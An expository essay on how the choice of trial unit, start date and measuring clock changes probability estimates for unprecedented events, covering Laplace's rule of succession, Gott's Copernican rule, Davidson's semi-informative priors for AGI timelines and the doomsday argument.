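# How the choice of trial unit and start date changes probability estimates for events that have never happened

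## The two rules and the choices they leave open

Forecasters sometimes have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, such as a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states or an accident with an AI system that kills millions. With no past cases to count, they often rely on the length of the record without the event. Two rules turn that length into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the rule of succession in the late eighteenth century, and the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published what he called a Copernican argument in 1993. The two rules rest on quite different arguments, but they give nearly the same formula for an event that has never happened. If the event has not happened during a time T, the probability that it will happen within a further time t is about t/(T+t).

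No single government has ever ruled the whole world, although states have existed for roughly 5,000 years. Counting from the earliest states, the probability that one will do so in the next 50 years is 50/5,050, or 1 per cent. But one could reasonably argue that nobody could have governed the whole world before messages could cross it quickly, and start counting in the early twentieth century, when telegraph cables first circled the globe. The record is then about 120 years long, and the probability is 50/170, or 29 per cent. Both calculations use the same history and formula, but the later start date makes the estimate about thirty times higher.

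### Laplace's rule of succession

The obvious estimate of a probability is the number of occurrences divided by the number of opportunities. For an event that has never happened, this estimate is zero whether the record covers one year or a thousand. An estimate of zero also implies that the event is certain never to happen. No finite record can support that certainty, since every event that has happened had a frequency of zero before its first occurrence.

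Laplace got around this by treating the chance itself as the unknown. The method divides the record into trials, where a trial is one counted opportunity for the event to occur, such as a day, a year or a rocket launch. It assumes that the event has the same chance p on every trial and that the trials do not influence one another. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) let an unknown p take "any value from zero to unity" and weighted all the values equally. Statisticians call a weighting fixed before anyone looks at the evidence a prior, and one that weights all values equally a uniform prior.

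The rest is a short calculation. If p had a known value, N trials in a row without the event would have probability (1 − p)^N. The average of this over all values of p is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N+1).

The same integral gives a probability of 1/(N+2) for N+1 trials without the event. Dividing this by 1/(N+1), the probability of N trials without the event, gives (N+1)/(N+2). This is the probability that the next trial passes without the event, given that the first N did. The probability that the event happens on the next trial is therefore 1 − (N+1)/(N+2) = 1/(N+2).

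Forecasters usually want to know about a longer period. For M further trials the same division gives (N+1)/(N+M+1) as the probability that all of them pass quietly, a result that Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces to Laplace himself. The probability of at least one occurrence is therefore

M/(N+M+1).

After 20 quiet years, the rule gives a 1/22 chance of an event in the coming year, and the formula gives a 20/41, or 49 per cent, chance over the next 20 years. Compounding a constant 1/22 over those 20 years would wrongly give 61 per cent, because each further quiet year lowers the estimate for the year after it.

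Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry on a website of mathematical explanations, also explains the rule without calculus, using billiard balls that come to rest at random along a table. One ball serves as a marker, and the next N balls all stop to its right. Another ball is then equally likely to land in any of the N+2 gaps that these N+1 balls leave, counting the two ends. Only one gap is to the left of the marker, so if landing there represents the event, the event's probability is 1/(N+2).

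The standard application is the sunrise. Zabell recounts that David Hume used the example in 1739 to argue that some lessons of experience are more than merely probable. Laplace later placed the beginning of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, counted a sunrise on each day, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. The probability of the unprecedented event, that the sun fails to rise, is therefore 1/1,826,215.

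For one morning this looks like near certainty, but over the 36,524 days of the next century the formula for M trials gives about a 2 per cent chance of at least one missed sunrise. Nobody should believe that figure, and Laplace did not. In his next sentence he warned that the odds of a sunrise are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs days and seasons and sees that nothing can at present stop it. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, attached a similar condition to his own sunrise calculation, which supposes "a previous total ignorance of nature". The logician Augustus De Morgan said the rule gives a minimum probability for something that has always happened so far, which other knowledge may raise. It follows that the rule gives a maximum probability for the unprecedented event. That seems too strong as a general principle. Knowledge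 of astronomy makes a missed sunrise far less likely than the rule allows, but an engineer who finds cracks in a dam ought to give its collapse a higher probability than its record without failure would suggest.

Laplace also had to choose a start date for his count, and he did not argue for his choice. He used five thousand years, the span of written history, although the sun had been rising for much longer. If he had counted from the formation of the Earth, about 4.5 billion years ago, the odds that the sun would rise the next day would have been more than a trillion to one. The trial unit was easier to choose because the sun has one opportunity a day to fail to rise. Few of the events that interest forecasters have such a natural unit.

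### Gott's Copernican rule

When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. Nothing was special about the timing of his trip, so he assumed that it fell at a random point in the Wall's life. This assumption is called the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who denied that the Earth has a special place. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, reproduces the reasoning. With probability one half, the visit fell in the middle two quarters of the Wall's life. At the start of that stretch the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. There was therefore an even chance that the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the method to the human species and estimated its total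 lifetime at 0.2 to 8 million years, with 95 per cent confidence.

The general formula takes two steps. Let T be the present age of the thing and r the fraction of its whole life that has already passed. If the moment of observation is random, r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Now the thing ends within a further time t exactly when its whole life comes to less than T+t, which is to say when r exceeds T/(T+t). The probability of that is

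1 − T/(T+t) = t/(T+t).

For the Wall, this gives a 75 per cent chance (24/32) of an end within 24 years and a 25 per cent chance of an end within two and two-thirds years. The difference is the 50 per cent chance of an end between those two times, which Gott found by dividing the Wall's life into quarters.

Applying the rule to an event that has never happened means treating the period without it as a lifetime, which ends when the event first occurs. Gott did something close to this in October 1999, when a reporter asked him about the next record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index. Gott (2007) recounts in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that there had been no such fall for 723 days, and that he predicted one, or the end of the index itself, between 7 November 1999 and the last day of 2076. A new record fall came in April 2000, within a window that was hard to miss because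 it ran from under three weeks to 77 years after the prediction.

Gott's argument requires the moment of observation to be random with respect to the start. He would not apply it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the core of his reasoning but stress, as he does, that it is for people with no other information about how long the thing lasts. Someone who walks in on a colleague's class and knows the timetable should use it to predict when the class will end. Caves is much more critical, and objects that an observer who knows a thing's age is no longer at a random moment of its life.

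### Why the two rules agree

Laplace's rule counts trials and Gott's measures time, so the comparison needs a conversion. Cut each year into k equal trials. A quiet record of T years is then N = kT trials, and a forecast of t years is M = kt trials. Put these into Laplace's formula and divide top and bottom by k:

kt/(kT + kt + 1) = t/(T + t + 1/k).

As the trials get shorter, 1/k goes to zero and the probability approaches t/(T+t). Sevilla and Erdil (2022) take this limit in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, following a suggestion from Eric Neyman, and recommend the result for events with no recorded occurrence. For a ten-year forecast after a century without the event, yearly trials give 9.01 per cent, monthly trials 9.08 per cent and the limit 9.09 per cent. The gap is wider when a single trial covers much of the record, because Laplace's rule gives the event a probability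 of one half in the first trial, however long that trial is.

The two arguments reach the same answer from different premises, but those premises are not independent, so the agreement does not confirm the answer.

Both rules begin from ignorance of how long such things usually take, so t can be compared only with T. Monton and Kierland show this by restating Gott's argument with a prior on the total duration. The prior that reproduces his predictions weights each duration in proportion to one divided by its length. They think the best justification for this prior is that it makes the predictions independent of the scale of measurement.

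### Hazard and exposure

So far T and t have been lengths of time, but they can also be amounts of other quantities. A bridge may be at risk from age or from the lorries that cross it. If the risk comes from lorries, crossings measure the opportunities for failure better than years do. The clock is the quantity used to measure opportunities for the event. The exposure is the amount of that quantity that accumulates over a period, and the hazard is the chance of the event per unit of exposure, given that it has not yet happened.

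Suppose the bridge has a constant hazard of 0.02 per year. If we divide the next ten years into n short, equal slices, the chance of collapse in each is 0.2/n. The bridge survives them all with probability (1 − 0.2/n)^n, which approaches e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, as the slices shrink, so the chance of collapse is 18 per cent. In general, with a constant hazard λ and an exposure x, the probability that nothing happens is e^(−λx). This is the simplest case of a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate.

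If the hazard is known, a quiet record adds nothing. Caves gives the example of an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes: after 15 minutes its prospects are exactly what they were at the start. The length of the record matters only because forecasters do not know the hazard. A long quiet stretch is more likely under a low hazard than under a high one, so it shifts weight towards the low ones. Give every possible λ the same prior weight, and the probability of a further quiet stretch t after a quiet stretch T is

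∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫₀^∞ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T+t).

Its complement is again t/(T+t). This result depends on the equal weighting. With the scale-invariant prior, which puts much more weight on low hazards, Sevilla and Erdil get the absurd answer that an event that has never happened is certain not to happen.

The formula depends only on the exposure ratio R, which is the exposure in the forecast period divided by the exposure since the start date. The probability is R/(1+R). A ratio of 1/100 gives 1 per cent, 1/10 gives 9 per cent, 1 gives 50 per cent and 10 gives 91 per cent. As long as R stays small, the probability is almost equal to R, so a tenfold change in R changes the probability nearly tenfold.

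### What the forecaster has to choose

Suppose the bridge opened 90 years ago and has never failed, and its owner wants the probability that it will fail in the next ten years. If time is measured in calendar years, R is 10/90 and the probability is 10 per cent.

One choice is the length of a trial. With years as trials, Laplace's rule gives 10/101, or 9.9 per cent, and with decades it gives 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Shortening the trials multiplies the past and future counts by the same number, so R does not change.

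Counting crossings instead of years changes the clock, which is a separate choice from the unit, although the two can look alike. If traffic has grown so much that the next ten years will bring as many crossings as the past 90, then R is 1 when measured in crossings and the probability is 50 per cent. Here the change of clock makes the future longer relative to the past, which dividing the calendar into smaller units cannot do.

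The start date is also a choice. If engineers replaced the main cables 30 years ago, the owner may treat the earlier 60 years as the record of a different bridge. In calendar years, R then becomes 10/30 and the probability rises to 25 per cent, because the later start date shortens the past record without changing the forecast period. The thirtyfold disagreement about world government came entirely from the choice of start date, since both estimates counted in years and looked 50 years ahead.

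## Dividing the same clock into smaller trials

Counting in decades rather than years lowered the bridge's estimated chance of failure only from 9.9 to 9.1 per cent. The bridge had a 90-year record, and the choice of unit matters more when the record is shorter. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region whose seismograph has run for ten years without registering an earthquake, where local architects want to know the chance of a quake in the next ten. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats a decade as one trial. She has observed one trial without a quake, so Laplace's rule gives 1/(1+2), or 1/3. Her assistant Byron counts ten yearly trials in the past and ten in the future, so the formula M/(N+M+1) gives 10/21, or 48 per cent. If they divided each decade into N trials, the answer would be N/(2N+1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

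All of these answers come from the same blank chart. Sevilla and Erdil call the result absurd, which seems right, since how we divide up time has no effect on the ground.

### The prior inside the trial length

The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. Laplace's rule gives the first trial an even chance whatever its length, so Ada began with a probability of 1/2 that the first decade would be quiet. Byron began with a probability of 1/2 for a quiet first year, then 2/3 for a quiet second year if the first was quiet, and so on. His initial probability of a quiet first decade was therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

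| Length of a trial | Trials in a decade | Prior probability of a quiet first decade | Chance of a quake in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 (33.3%) |
| Year | 10 | 1/11 | 10/21 (47.6%) |
| Month | 120 | 1/121 | 120/241 (49.8%) |
| Limit | Unlimited | 0 | 1/2 (50%) |

With monthly trials, the seismologists would have started out more than 99 per cent sure of a quake in the first decade, even though they claimed to know nothing about the region.

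Because the first trial has an even chance of producing the event, the median wait for the event, as judged at the start date, is the length of one trial. Ada's choice therefore implies a median wait of ten years and Byron's one year, though neither meant to express a view about that. In the formula t/(T+t+1/k), the trial length in years, 1/k, has the same effect as that many extra years without the event. For Ada, the formula gives 10/(10+10+10).

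As long as a trial is no longer than the record, the formula gives an answer between t/(2T+t) and t/(T+t). Two forecasters who differ only in trial length will therefore get estimates within a factor of two of each other, and usually much closer. For an event that happened four times in the past year, Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* estimates the chance that the next week passes without one at 90.7 per cent with weekly trials, 90.8 per cent with daily trials and 90.9 per cent with one-minute trials.

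### A prior that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a prior that would give the same predictions in any unit of time. They dropped trials and put the prior directly on the hazard λ. Let f(λ) be the weight on a hazard of λ per year. The same hazard measured per month is μ = λ/12, and rewriting the prior in terms of μ turns it into 12f(12μ). A forecaster who had worked in months from the beginning would have written f(μ). For the two to agree under any change of unit, the prior must satisfy

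c f(cμ) = f(μ)

for every positive c and μ. Setting μ = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the prior is proportional to 1/λ.

Statisticians call this the scale-invariant prior. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of hazards, such as 0.001 to 0.01 per year and 0.01 to 0.1 per year. *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic* credits a version of the argument to the physicist Edwin Jaynes and adds that, strictly, the argument applies only to a rate per unit of time, because an expected number of events has no unit to change.

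There are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so the total weight is infinite. Such a prior is called improper, and it is usable only if the evidence makes the total finite. After S occurrences in a time T, the weight on λ is proportional to

λ^(S−1) e^(−λT).

With the prior 1/λ, the total weight across all hazards λ is finite once the event has happened at least once. After S occurrences in time T, the probability that a further time t passes without another is (1+t/T)^(−S). With no occurrences, the weight on each hazard is e^(−λT)/λ, and the total is infinite. A record without events counts heavily against high hazards, but it hardly distinguishes a hazard of one in a million from one in a billion, so each of the infinitely many tenfold ranges at the low end keeps about the same weight. Setting S = 0 in the formula gives a probability of 1 that nothing happens. Harold Jeffreys, the British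 geophysicist and statistician, recommended this prior for such rates, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) observes that he overlooked its failure when there are no occurrences.

If the seismologists try to fix the prior by excluding absurdly low hazards, the cutoff largely determines the answer, and ten quiet years provide no evidence about where to put it. Ruling out anything below one in a million per year gives a 6.3 per cent chance of a quake in the next decade. Lowering the cutoff to one in a trillion reduces that chance to 2.8 per cent.

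### Adding a virtual success

Sevilla and Erdil instead add an imaginary, or "virtual", occurrence of the event to the record. A trial is called a success if the event occurs and a failure if it doesn't. Laplace's 1/(N+2) is the frequency of success in a record of N observed failures plus one virtual success and one virtual failure. The Haldane prior adds neither, so after N failures it gives the observed frequency of zero.

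In continuous time, adding one virtual success means putting S = 1 into the formula although nothing has happened. The weight on λ becomes e^(−λT), the probability of a quiet period becomes T/(T+t), and the chance of the event is t/(T+t) again. Sevilla and Erdil call the general formula the time-invariant Laplace's rule. They recommend adding the virtual success to records that contain occurrences too, since otherwise a record with one occurrence would give the same forecast as a record with none. (They make an exception for a record that begins with an occurrence.)

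Multiplying 1/λ by λ leaves a constant, so the virtual success gives every hazard equal weight. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* reports a defence of such a prior for physics experiments, on the grounds that a rational scientist's prior should not contradict what the detector could observe. That seems reasonable when someone designed the detector hoping for a signal, but it is less persuasive for a record whose length nobody chose with the event in mind.

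Nor does independence from the unit require exactly one virtual success. Give λ a weight proportional to λ^(v−1), where v is the number of virtual successes, and the chance of the event after a quiet record is

1 − (T/(T+t))^v.

Only the ratio of T to t matters, whatever the value of v. The Jeffreys prior for this problem, 1/√λ, has v = 1/2. Jeffreys derived it by requiring that a prior not depend on how the analyst expresses the unknown, for example as a rate or as the mean time between events. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends this prior for counting meteors, where a session with no sightings gives an estimate of half a meteor per session. For the earthquake, the prior gives a 29 per cent chance instead of 50.

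*Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) treats the uniform prior, 1/√λ and 1/λ as three candidates for a prior free of subjective influence. In the seismologists' case, these priors give estimates of 50, 29 and 0 per cent respectively, a wider spread than the choice between decades and years produced.

Past occurrences would narrow the gap between the estimates. Sevilla and Erdil calculate the chance that Chile has no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With three recorded quakes, the scale-invariant prior gives 38 per cent and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24 per cent. With fourteen, the scale-invariant prior gives 44 per cent and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40 per cent. For an event that has never happened, the virtual success is the only success in the calculation, so replacing it with half a success roughly halves a small probability, however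 long the record.

Sevilla and Erdil have another argument for a whole virtual success. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones for ever, where the first one marks the event. A standard way of encoding k gives each program a weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, the probability of at least fN more is approximately

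∫_{(1+f)N}^∞ dx/x² ÷ ∫_N^∞ dx/x² = 1/(1+f),

which is T/(T+t) when f = t/T. But weights proportional to 1/k^1.5 would have given the answer for half a virtual success, so the argument moves the choice into the encoding. It also leaves out the program that prints zeros for ever. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that, if they admitted it, it would take more and more of the weight as the zeros accumulated.

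### Events that should take a long time

The virtual success makes very low hazards unlikely, so Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives too high a probability when there was good reason to expect a long wait, and that the error is worst when the record is short. As T shrinks towards zero, t/(T+t) approaches 1 for any forecast period. The rule would give a building that has stood for one month a 12/13, or 92 per cent, chance of demolition within the next year.

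Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. If someone had applied Laplace's rule then with two-year trials, the probability of AGI by 1966 would have been 5/6, or 83 per cent. Yearly trials would have given 10/11, or 91 per cent, and monthly trials 120/121, or 99.2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, which has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, gives 82 per cent with yearly trials.

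These figures vary with the trial length, and all of them are far too high. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, as people knew in 1956. Davidson traces both problems to the 50% chance of success that these priors give the first trial.

His repair is to let the forecaster choose that chance. The first-trial probability, written 1/γ, is the probability of the event on the first trial, before any failure. With v virtual successes and w virtual failures, it equals v/(v+w). After N real failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

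v/(v+w+N) = 1/(γ+N/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where γ = 2 and v = 1. A larger γ lowers the estimate from the start, while a smaller v makes each failure lower it faster.

With one virtual success, the next trial fails with probability (γ+N−1)/(γ+N). The probability that M trials in a row all fail is a product of M such fractions, in which N rises by one each time:

(γ+N−1)/(γ+N) × (γ+N)/(γ+N+1) × … × (γ+N+M−2)/(γ+N+M−1).

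Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (γ−1+N)/(γ−1+N+M). The chance of at least one success is therefore

M/(γ−1+N+M).

The prior now counts as γ−1 extra failures. A forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/10 and sees ten failures is in the same position as one who starts with 1/20 and has seen none.

To stop the trial length from affecting the answer, the forecaster fixes a probability over some natural period and works out γ from that. Davidson uses the example of a 10 per cent chance in the first 20 years. With yearly trials, 20/(γ−1+20) must equal 0.1, so γ−1 is 180. With monthly trials, 240/(γ−1+240) must equal 0.1, so γ−1 is 2,160. Suppose Ada and Byron had agreed on this prior for earthquakes. After ten quiet years, the chance of a quake in the next ten is 10/(180+10+10) with yearly trials and 120/(2,160+120+120) with monthly trials, and both are 5 per cent.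 They match because cutting each year into k trials multiplies every term in the fraction by k, which cancels.

A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's framework, objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut thing, let alone something with a sensible probability. The objection has some force against anyone who tries to guess 1/γ directly. But with one virtual success, γ−1 trials is also the median wait at the start date. If τ is that wait in years, the formula becomes

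t/(τ+T+t),

and the trials have disappeared. The forecaster still has to defend a value of τ, such as the 180 years in the earthquake example, but that is a question about earthquakes rather than about calendars. Jonas Moss, whose approach Sevilla and Erdil summarise, would instead choose a natural unit, apply the uniform prior to it and convert the result to other units. This too removes the inconsistency, though it sets the median wait at one natural unit, which will often be hard to believe.

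The number of virtual successes is still a matter of judgement. Davidson starts with an annual probability of 1/100 and compares how far a century of failure lowers it. It falls to 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/300 with 0.5, 1/200 with one and 1/110 with ten. He thinks the estimate falls much too fast with 0.1, because 50 years of failure would cut it to 1/600 even though such a run would not be very surprising at 1/100 a year. With ten he thinks it falls much too slowly, because a century of failure has only about a 37 per cent chance at 1/100 a year and should lower the estimate further than 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

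He also gives a little weight to the shape of the prior. He thinks its density should rise as the probability approaches zero, which rules out more than one virtual success. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008), which deals with data made up entirely of zeros, argues that the density should not rise without limit, which rules out fewer than one. Exactly one virtual success meets both conditions, but these are preferences about the shape of a curve, and no record of failures could confirm them.

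Sevilla and Erdil accept that a prior based on background information is better when such information exists, and offer their rule as a quick estimate when it does not. In either approach, trial length matters only while there have been few trials or the prior outweighs the record. By the start of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Trials of two years, one year and one month then give a 19.5, 19.8 and 20.0 per cent chance of AGI in the following 16 years. For the first ten of those 64 years, the same trial lengths gave chances ranging from 83 to 99.2 per cent.

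All three estimates still rest on an assumed median wait of two years or less from 1956, so their agreement does not make 20 per cent a good estimate. Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 per year lowers the estimate to 4 per cent. With that prior, 299 virtual failures outweigh the 64 real ones, so changing the unit without adjusting the prior again changes the result substantially. A forecaster who switched to months but kept 1/300 as the first-trial probability would get 15 per cent.

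## Counting on a different clock

A change of trial length leaves the exposure ratio R alone, but counting flights or births instead of years can change it. If a quantity averaged x per year over a record of T years and will average y per year over the next t years, its exposures are xT and yt, and

R = (y/x) × (t/T).

The probability of the event is still R/(1+R), so a new clock changes the estimate only if the quantity will accumulate faster or slower in the coming years than it did on average in the past.

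### Steady, growing and logarithmic clocks

Suppose a country's airlines have flown for 70 years without a certain kind of accident, and an insurer wants the probability of one in the next ten years. If the number of flights per year has never changed and never will, x equals y and R is 10/70. The probability is 12.5 per cent, the same as when counting in years, whether the airlines make a hundred flights a year or ten million.

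Now suppose that flights have grown by 11 per cent a year throughout and will go on doing so. Write the rate of flying s years after the start date as ae^(gs), where g is 0.104 because e^0.104 is 1.11. The flights in the record then add up to a(e^(gT) − 1)/g, and those in the forecast period to a(e^(g(T+t)) − e^(gT))/g. Dividing the second by the first gives

R = (e^(gt) − 1)/(1 − e^(−gT)).

After 70 years e^(−gT) is less than 1/1,000, so R is almost exactly e^(gt) − 1, and R/(1+R) becomes

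1 − e^(−gt).

For the next ten years, this gives a probability of 65 per cent. The formula no longer includes the length of the record. The estimate would be 66 per cent after 30 years of growth and 65 per cent after 700, whereas counting years instead of flights would give 25 per cent and 1.4 per cent. The distant past has little effect because the number of flights doubles every 6.6 years at this rate of growth, so each 6.6-year period has about as many flights as all the years before it.

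The expression 1 − e^(−gt) is also the probability that an event with a constant hazard of g per year happens within t years. Each quiet year lowers the estimated hazard per flight, but the growth in flights cancels the reduction, so the chance of an accident in the coming year stays at about 10 per cent. After the first ten years, an insurer using this method would have put the probability of 60 more quiet years at about 1 in 800. Counting in calendar years would have given 10/70, or 14 per cent. The quiet record is therefore some evidence against using flights as the trial unit, at least when combined with Laplace's prior. An insurer who had expected a very low hazard per flight from the outset, as Davidson's first-trial probabilities allow, would have been less surprised by the record.

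Each flight is a separate chance of an accident, but the ten-thousandth researcher on a problem may add much less than the tenth. A forecaster might therefore treat each doubling of research effort as one trial. If effort grows by 11 per cent a year, 70 years contain 10.5 doublings and the next ten years contain 1.5. The ratio of future to past doublings is again 1/7, because steady growth spaces doublings evenly in time. Laplace's rule then gives 1.5/(10.5+1.5+1), or 11.5 per cent. If each trial is a smaller and smaller fraction of a doubling, the answer approaches the 12.5 per cent from calendar time.

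Counting doublings also requires a starting level above zero. Annual effort has one, but cumulative effort starts at zero, and doubling zero gives zero. Anyone who counts doublings of cumulative effort must therefore decide how much effort came before the first doubling.

Estimates based on doublings and estimates based on years stop agreeing when the growth rate changes. In the table, the 70 years of 11 per cent growth stay the same, and only growth over the next ten years varies.

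| Growth in the next ten years | Years | Total input | Doublings of annual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 51% | 0% |
| 11% a year | 12.5% | 65% | 12.5% |
| 22% a year | 12.5% | 77% | 21% |

An estimate of zero would be absurd for the airlines, which would still be making record numbers of flights every year. It makes more sense for a search in which repeating last year's effort covers only ground people have already searched, though even there zero seems too low.

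### Humanity in years and in births

Gott (1993) took the human species to be about 200,000 years old, which gives it an even chance of lasting at least another 200,000 years and a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, objects that the human population has not been constant, so the argument needs a "population clock" that counts each birth as one unit. He estimates that there have been about 60 billion births so far. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births, with a median of 60 billion.

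Converting a number of births into years requires a forecast of the birth rate. In a scenario from Our World in Data, a stable population of about 11 billion has 125 million births a year, so 60 billion births take 480 years. In Bostrom's example, 12 billion people live 80 years each, and the species has a 75 per cent chance of ending within 1,200 years. A smaller population or much longer lives would lengthen these periods.

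So the median future is 200,000 years when we count years and about 500 years when we count births. The probability of extinction in the next century is 0.05 per cent (100/200,100) in years and 17 per cent (12.5/72.5) in births. The Our World in Data scenario runs for 800,000 years and contains about 100 trillion births. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is 20 per cent when we count years and 0.06 per cent when we count births.

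Nobody knows the number of past births precisely. Machine Design's *Do people living today outnumber all those who have died* reports an estimate by the demographer Carl Haub of just over 106 billion. Using that figure would raise the median from 480 to about 850 years, a small change compared with the 400-fold gap between the clocks. The start date also makes little difference to the count of births. Haub's growth figures begin in 50,000 BC. If the population before then was 100,000, with his early rate of 80 births per 1,000 people a year, starting 150,000 years earlier would add only 1.2 billion births, but it would roughly quadruple the record in years.

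Gott counted years in his forecast for the species, but he counted people in another argument. Bostrom reports that Gott put the chance of humans colonising the galaxy at about one in a billion, on the grounds that colonisation would mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past. In *A Grim Reckoning* (1997), an article for *New Scientist*, Gott wrote that you probably live in a century with a high population, because most people are born in such centuries. This seems right for a randomly chosen person, but it undermines the use of years, since such a person is not at a random point on the calendar.

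Gott's failure to use other evidence about human survival does not fully explain the gap. The philosopher John Leslie defended a version of the argument in which each person starts with their own probabilities and then adjusts them for their place in the order of births. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses, that there will be 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion. Someone born about 60 billionth is a thousand times more likely to have that exact place under the first hypothesis, because there are a thousand times fewer places. A prior probability of 5 per cent for the smaller total therefore rises to 98 per cent.

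At 125 million births a year, the species would last about 201,000 years under the first hypothesis and 1.8 million under the second. If we treat the present as a random year rather than a random birth, our position is only nine times more likely under the first hypothesis than under the second, which raises the probability of the first from 5 per cent to 32 per cent. Even with a prior, the estimate still depends on whether we count births or years.

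### Why indifference cannot hold on both clocks

Treating the present as random on one clock contradicts treating it as random on the other, so we cannot assume both and average the results. Suppose that the species lasts 200,000 years and that births double every century. Half of all people are then born in the last century, so a random person has an even chance of being one of them, while a random year has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling in that century. The present cannot have both probabilities of falling there. Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, points out that sampling from times and sampling from people agree only if birthdates are spread evenly over the life of the species.

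The principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them, has long faced this difficulty. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about their sizes. If we are indifferent over lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, out of a maximum of one, so indifference over areas gives 1/4. Its volume is at most an eighth of a cubic foot, again out of a maximum of one, so indifference over volumes gives 1/8.

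Joseph Bertrand had published similar cases in 1889. In the best known, the problem is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4.

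Van Fraassen's cube problem gives different answers depending on whether we use length or volume, because the two are not proportional to each other. Probability estimates can change in the same way when we count births instead of years in a growing population. Measuring the cubes in inches rather than feet changes none of the answers, because lengths in inches and feet are proportional.

Goodman made this objection to Gott in *Nature* in 1994. As Sober reports it, someone who knows nothing about how many years a thing will last knows nothing about the square or the square root of that number either, and indifference over each gives a different forecast. If elapsed time to the power k is what we treat as evenly spread, the chance of an end within a further t is

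1 − (T/(T+t))^k.

For the human species, counting in years gives a median future of 200,000 years, counting in squared years gives about 83,000, and counting in square roots of years gives 600,000. Squared years are the right clock for an event whose opportunities per year grow in a straight line from zero, because the cumulative number of opportunities is then proportional to the square of elapsed time. Raising time to the power k gives the same formula as assuming k virtual successes, so choosing between squares and square roots has the same effect on the answer as choosing between two virtual successes and half of one.

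Gott replied that some versions of the principle of indifference are valid, including his Copernican principle. This does not determine which clock to use, because we can treat our place among the births as ordinary just as easily as our place among the years.

Monton and Kierland's defence also leaves the matter unsettled, because it answers only part of Goodman's objection. They call Gott's scale-invariant prior one kind of principle of indifference, and this prior keeps its form when we replace years with their squares or square roots. But Gott also assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within the duration. If that is true in years, it is false in squared years, which is why the forecasts above differ even though they all use the same prior.

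Choosing a clock therefore requires a reason beyond the principle of indifference itself. Michael Huemer, for example, proposes applying the principle to the quantity that explains the others.

### Whether the present is a random moment

In Sober's reconstruction, the first premise of Gott's argument is that we may treat the present as a random draw from the times at which a thing exists. Goodman's objection and Bostrom's population clock both concern which "times" this premise refers to. Sober's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed to count in years.

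Sober thinks the first premise is an empirical claim and probably false. It implies much more than Gott's wide intervals. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. If the premise holds for repressive regimes of that age, one in 40 should fall within the next 1.3 years and one in 40 should last more than another 1,950. Sober bets that the second proportion is far lower. He compares testing the premise by Gott's successes to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads.

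The premise implies that older species will usually outlast younger ones. Sober counters with the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that, within various groups, the chance that a genus or family dies out does not depend on its age, though he concedes that genera and families are not species. Among adult humans, the older person usually has less time left. Sober expects most biologists to say that if we have no data on how age relates to survival, we should collect some.

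Monton and Kierland answer that this is not much help when data are hard to get, or when we need a forecast before they arrive. They imagine a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, with signs showing that one has been shooting for minutes and the other for years. It would be surprising to see the second stop just then, but not the first. One objection is that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers last slightly longer than the second one has so far, so its stopping then would not be unusual. Monton and Kierland reply that there are many more possibilities in which it would be unusual.

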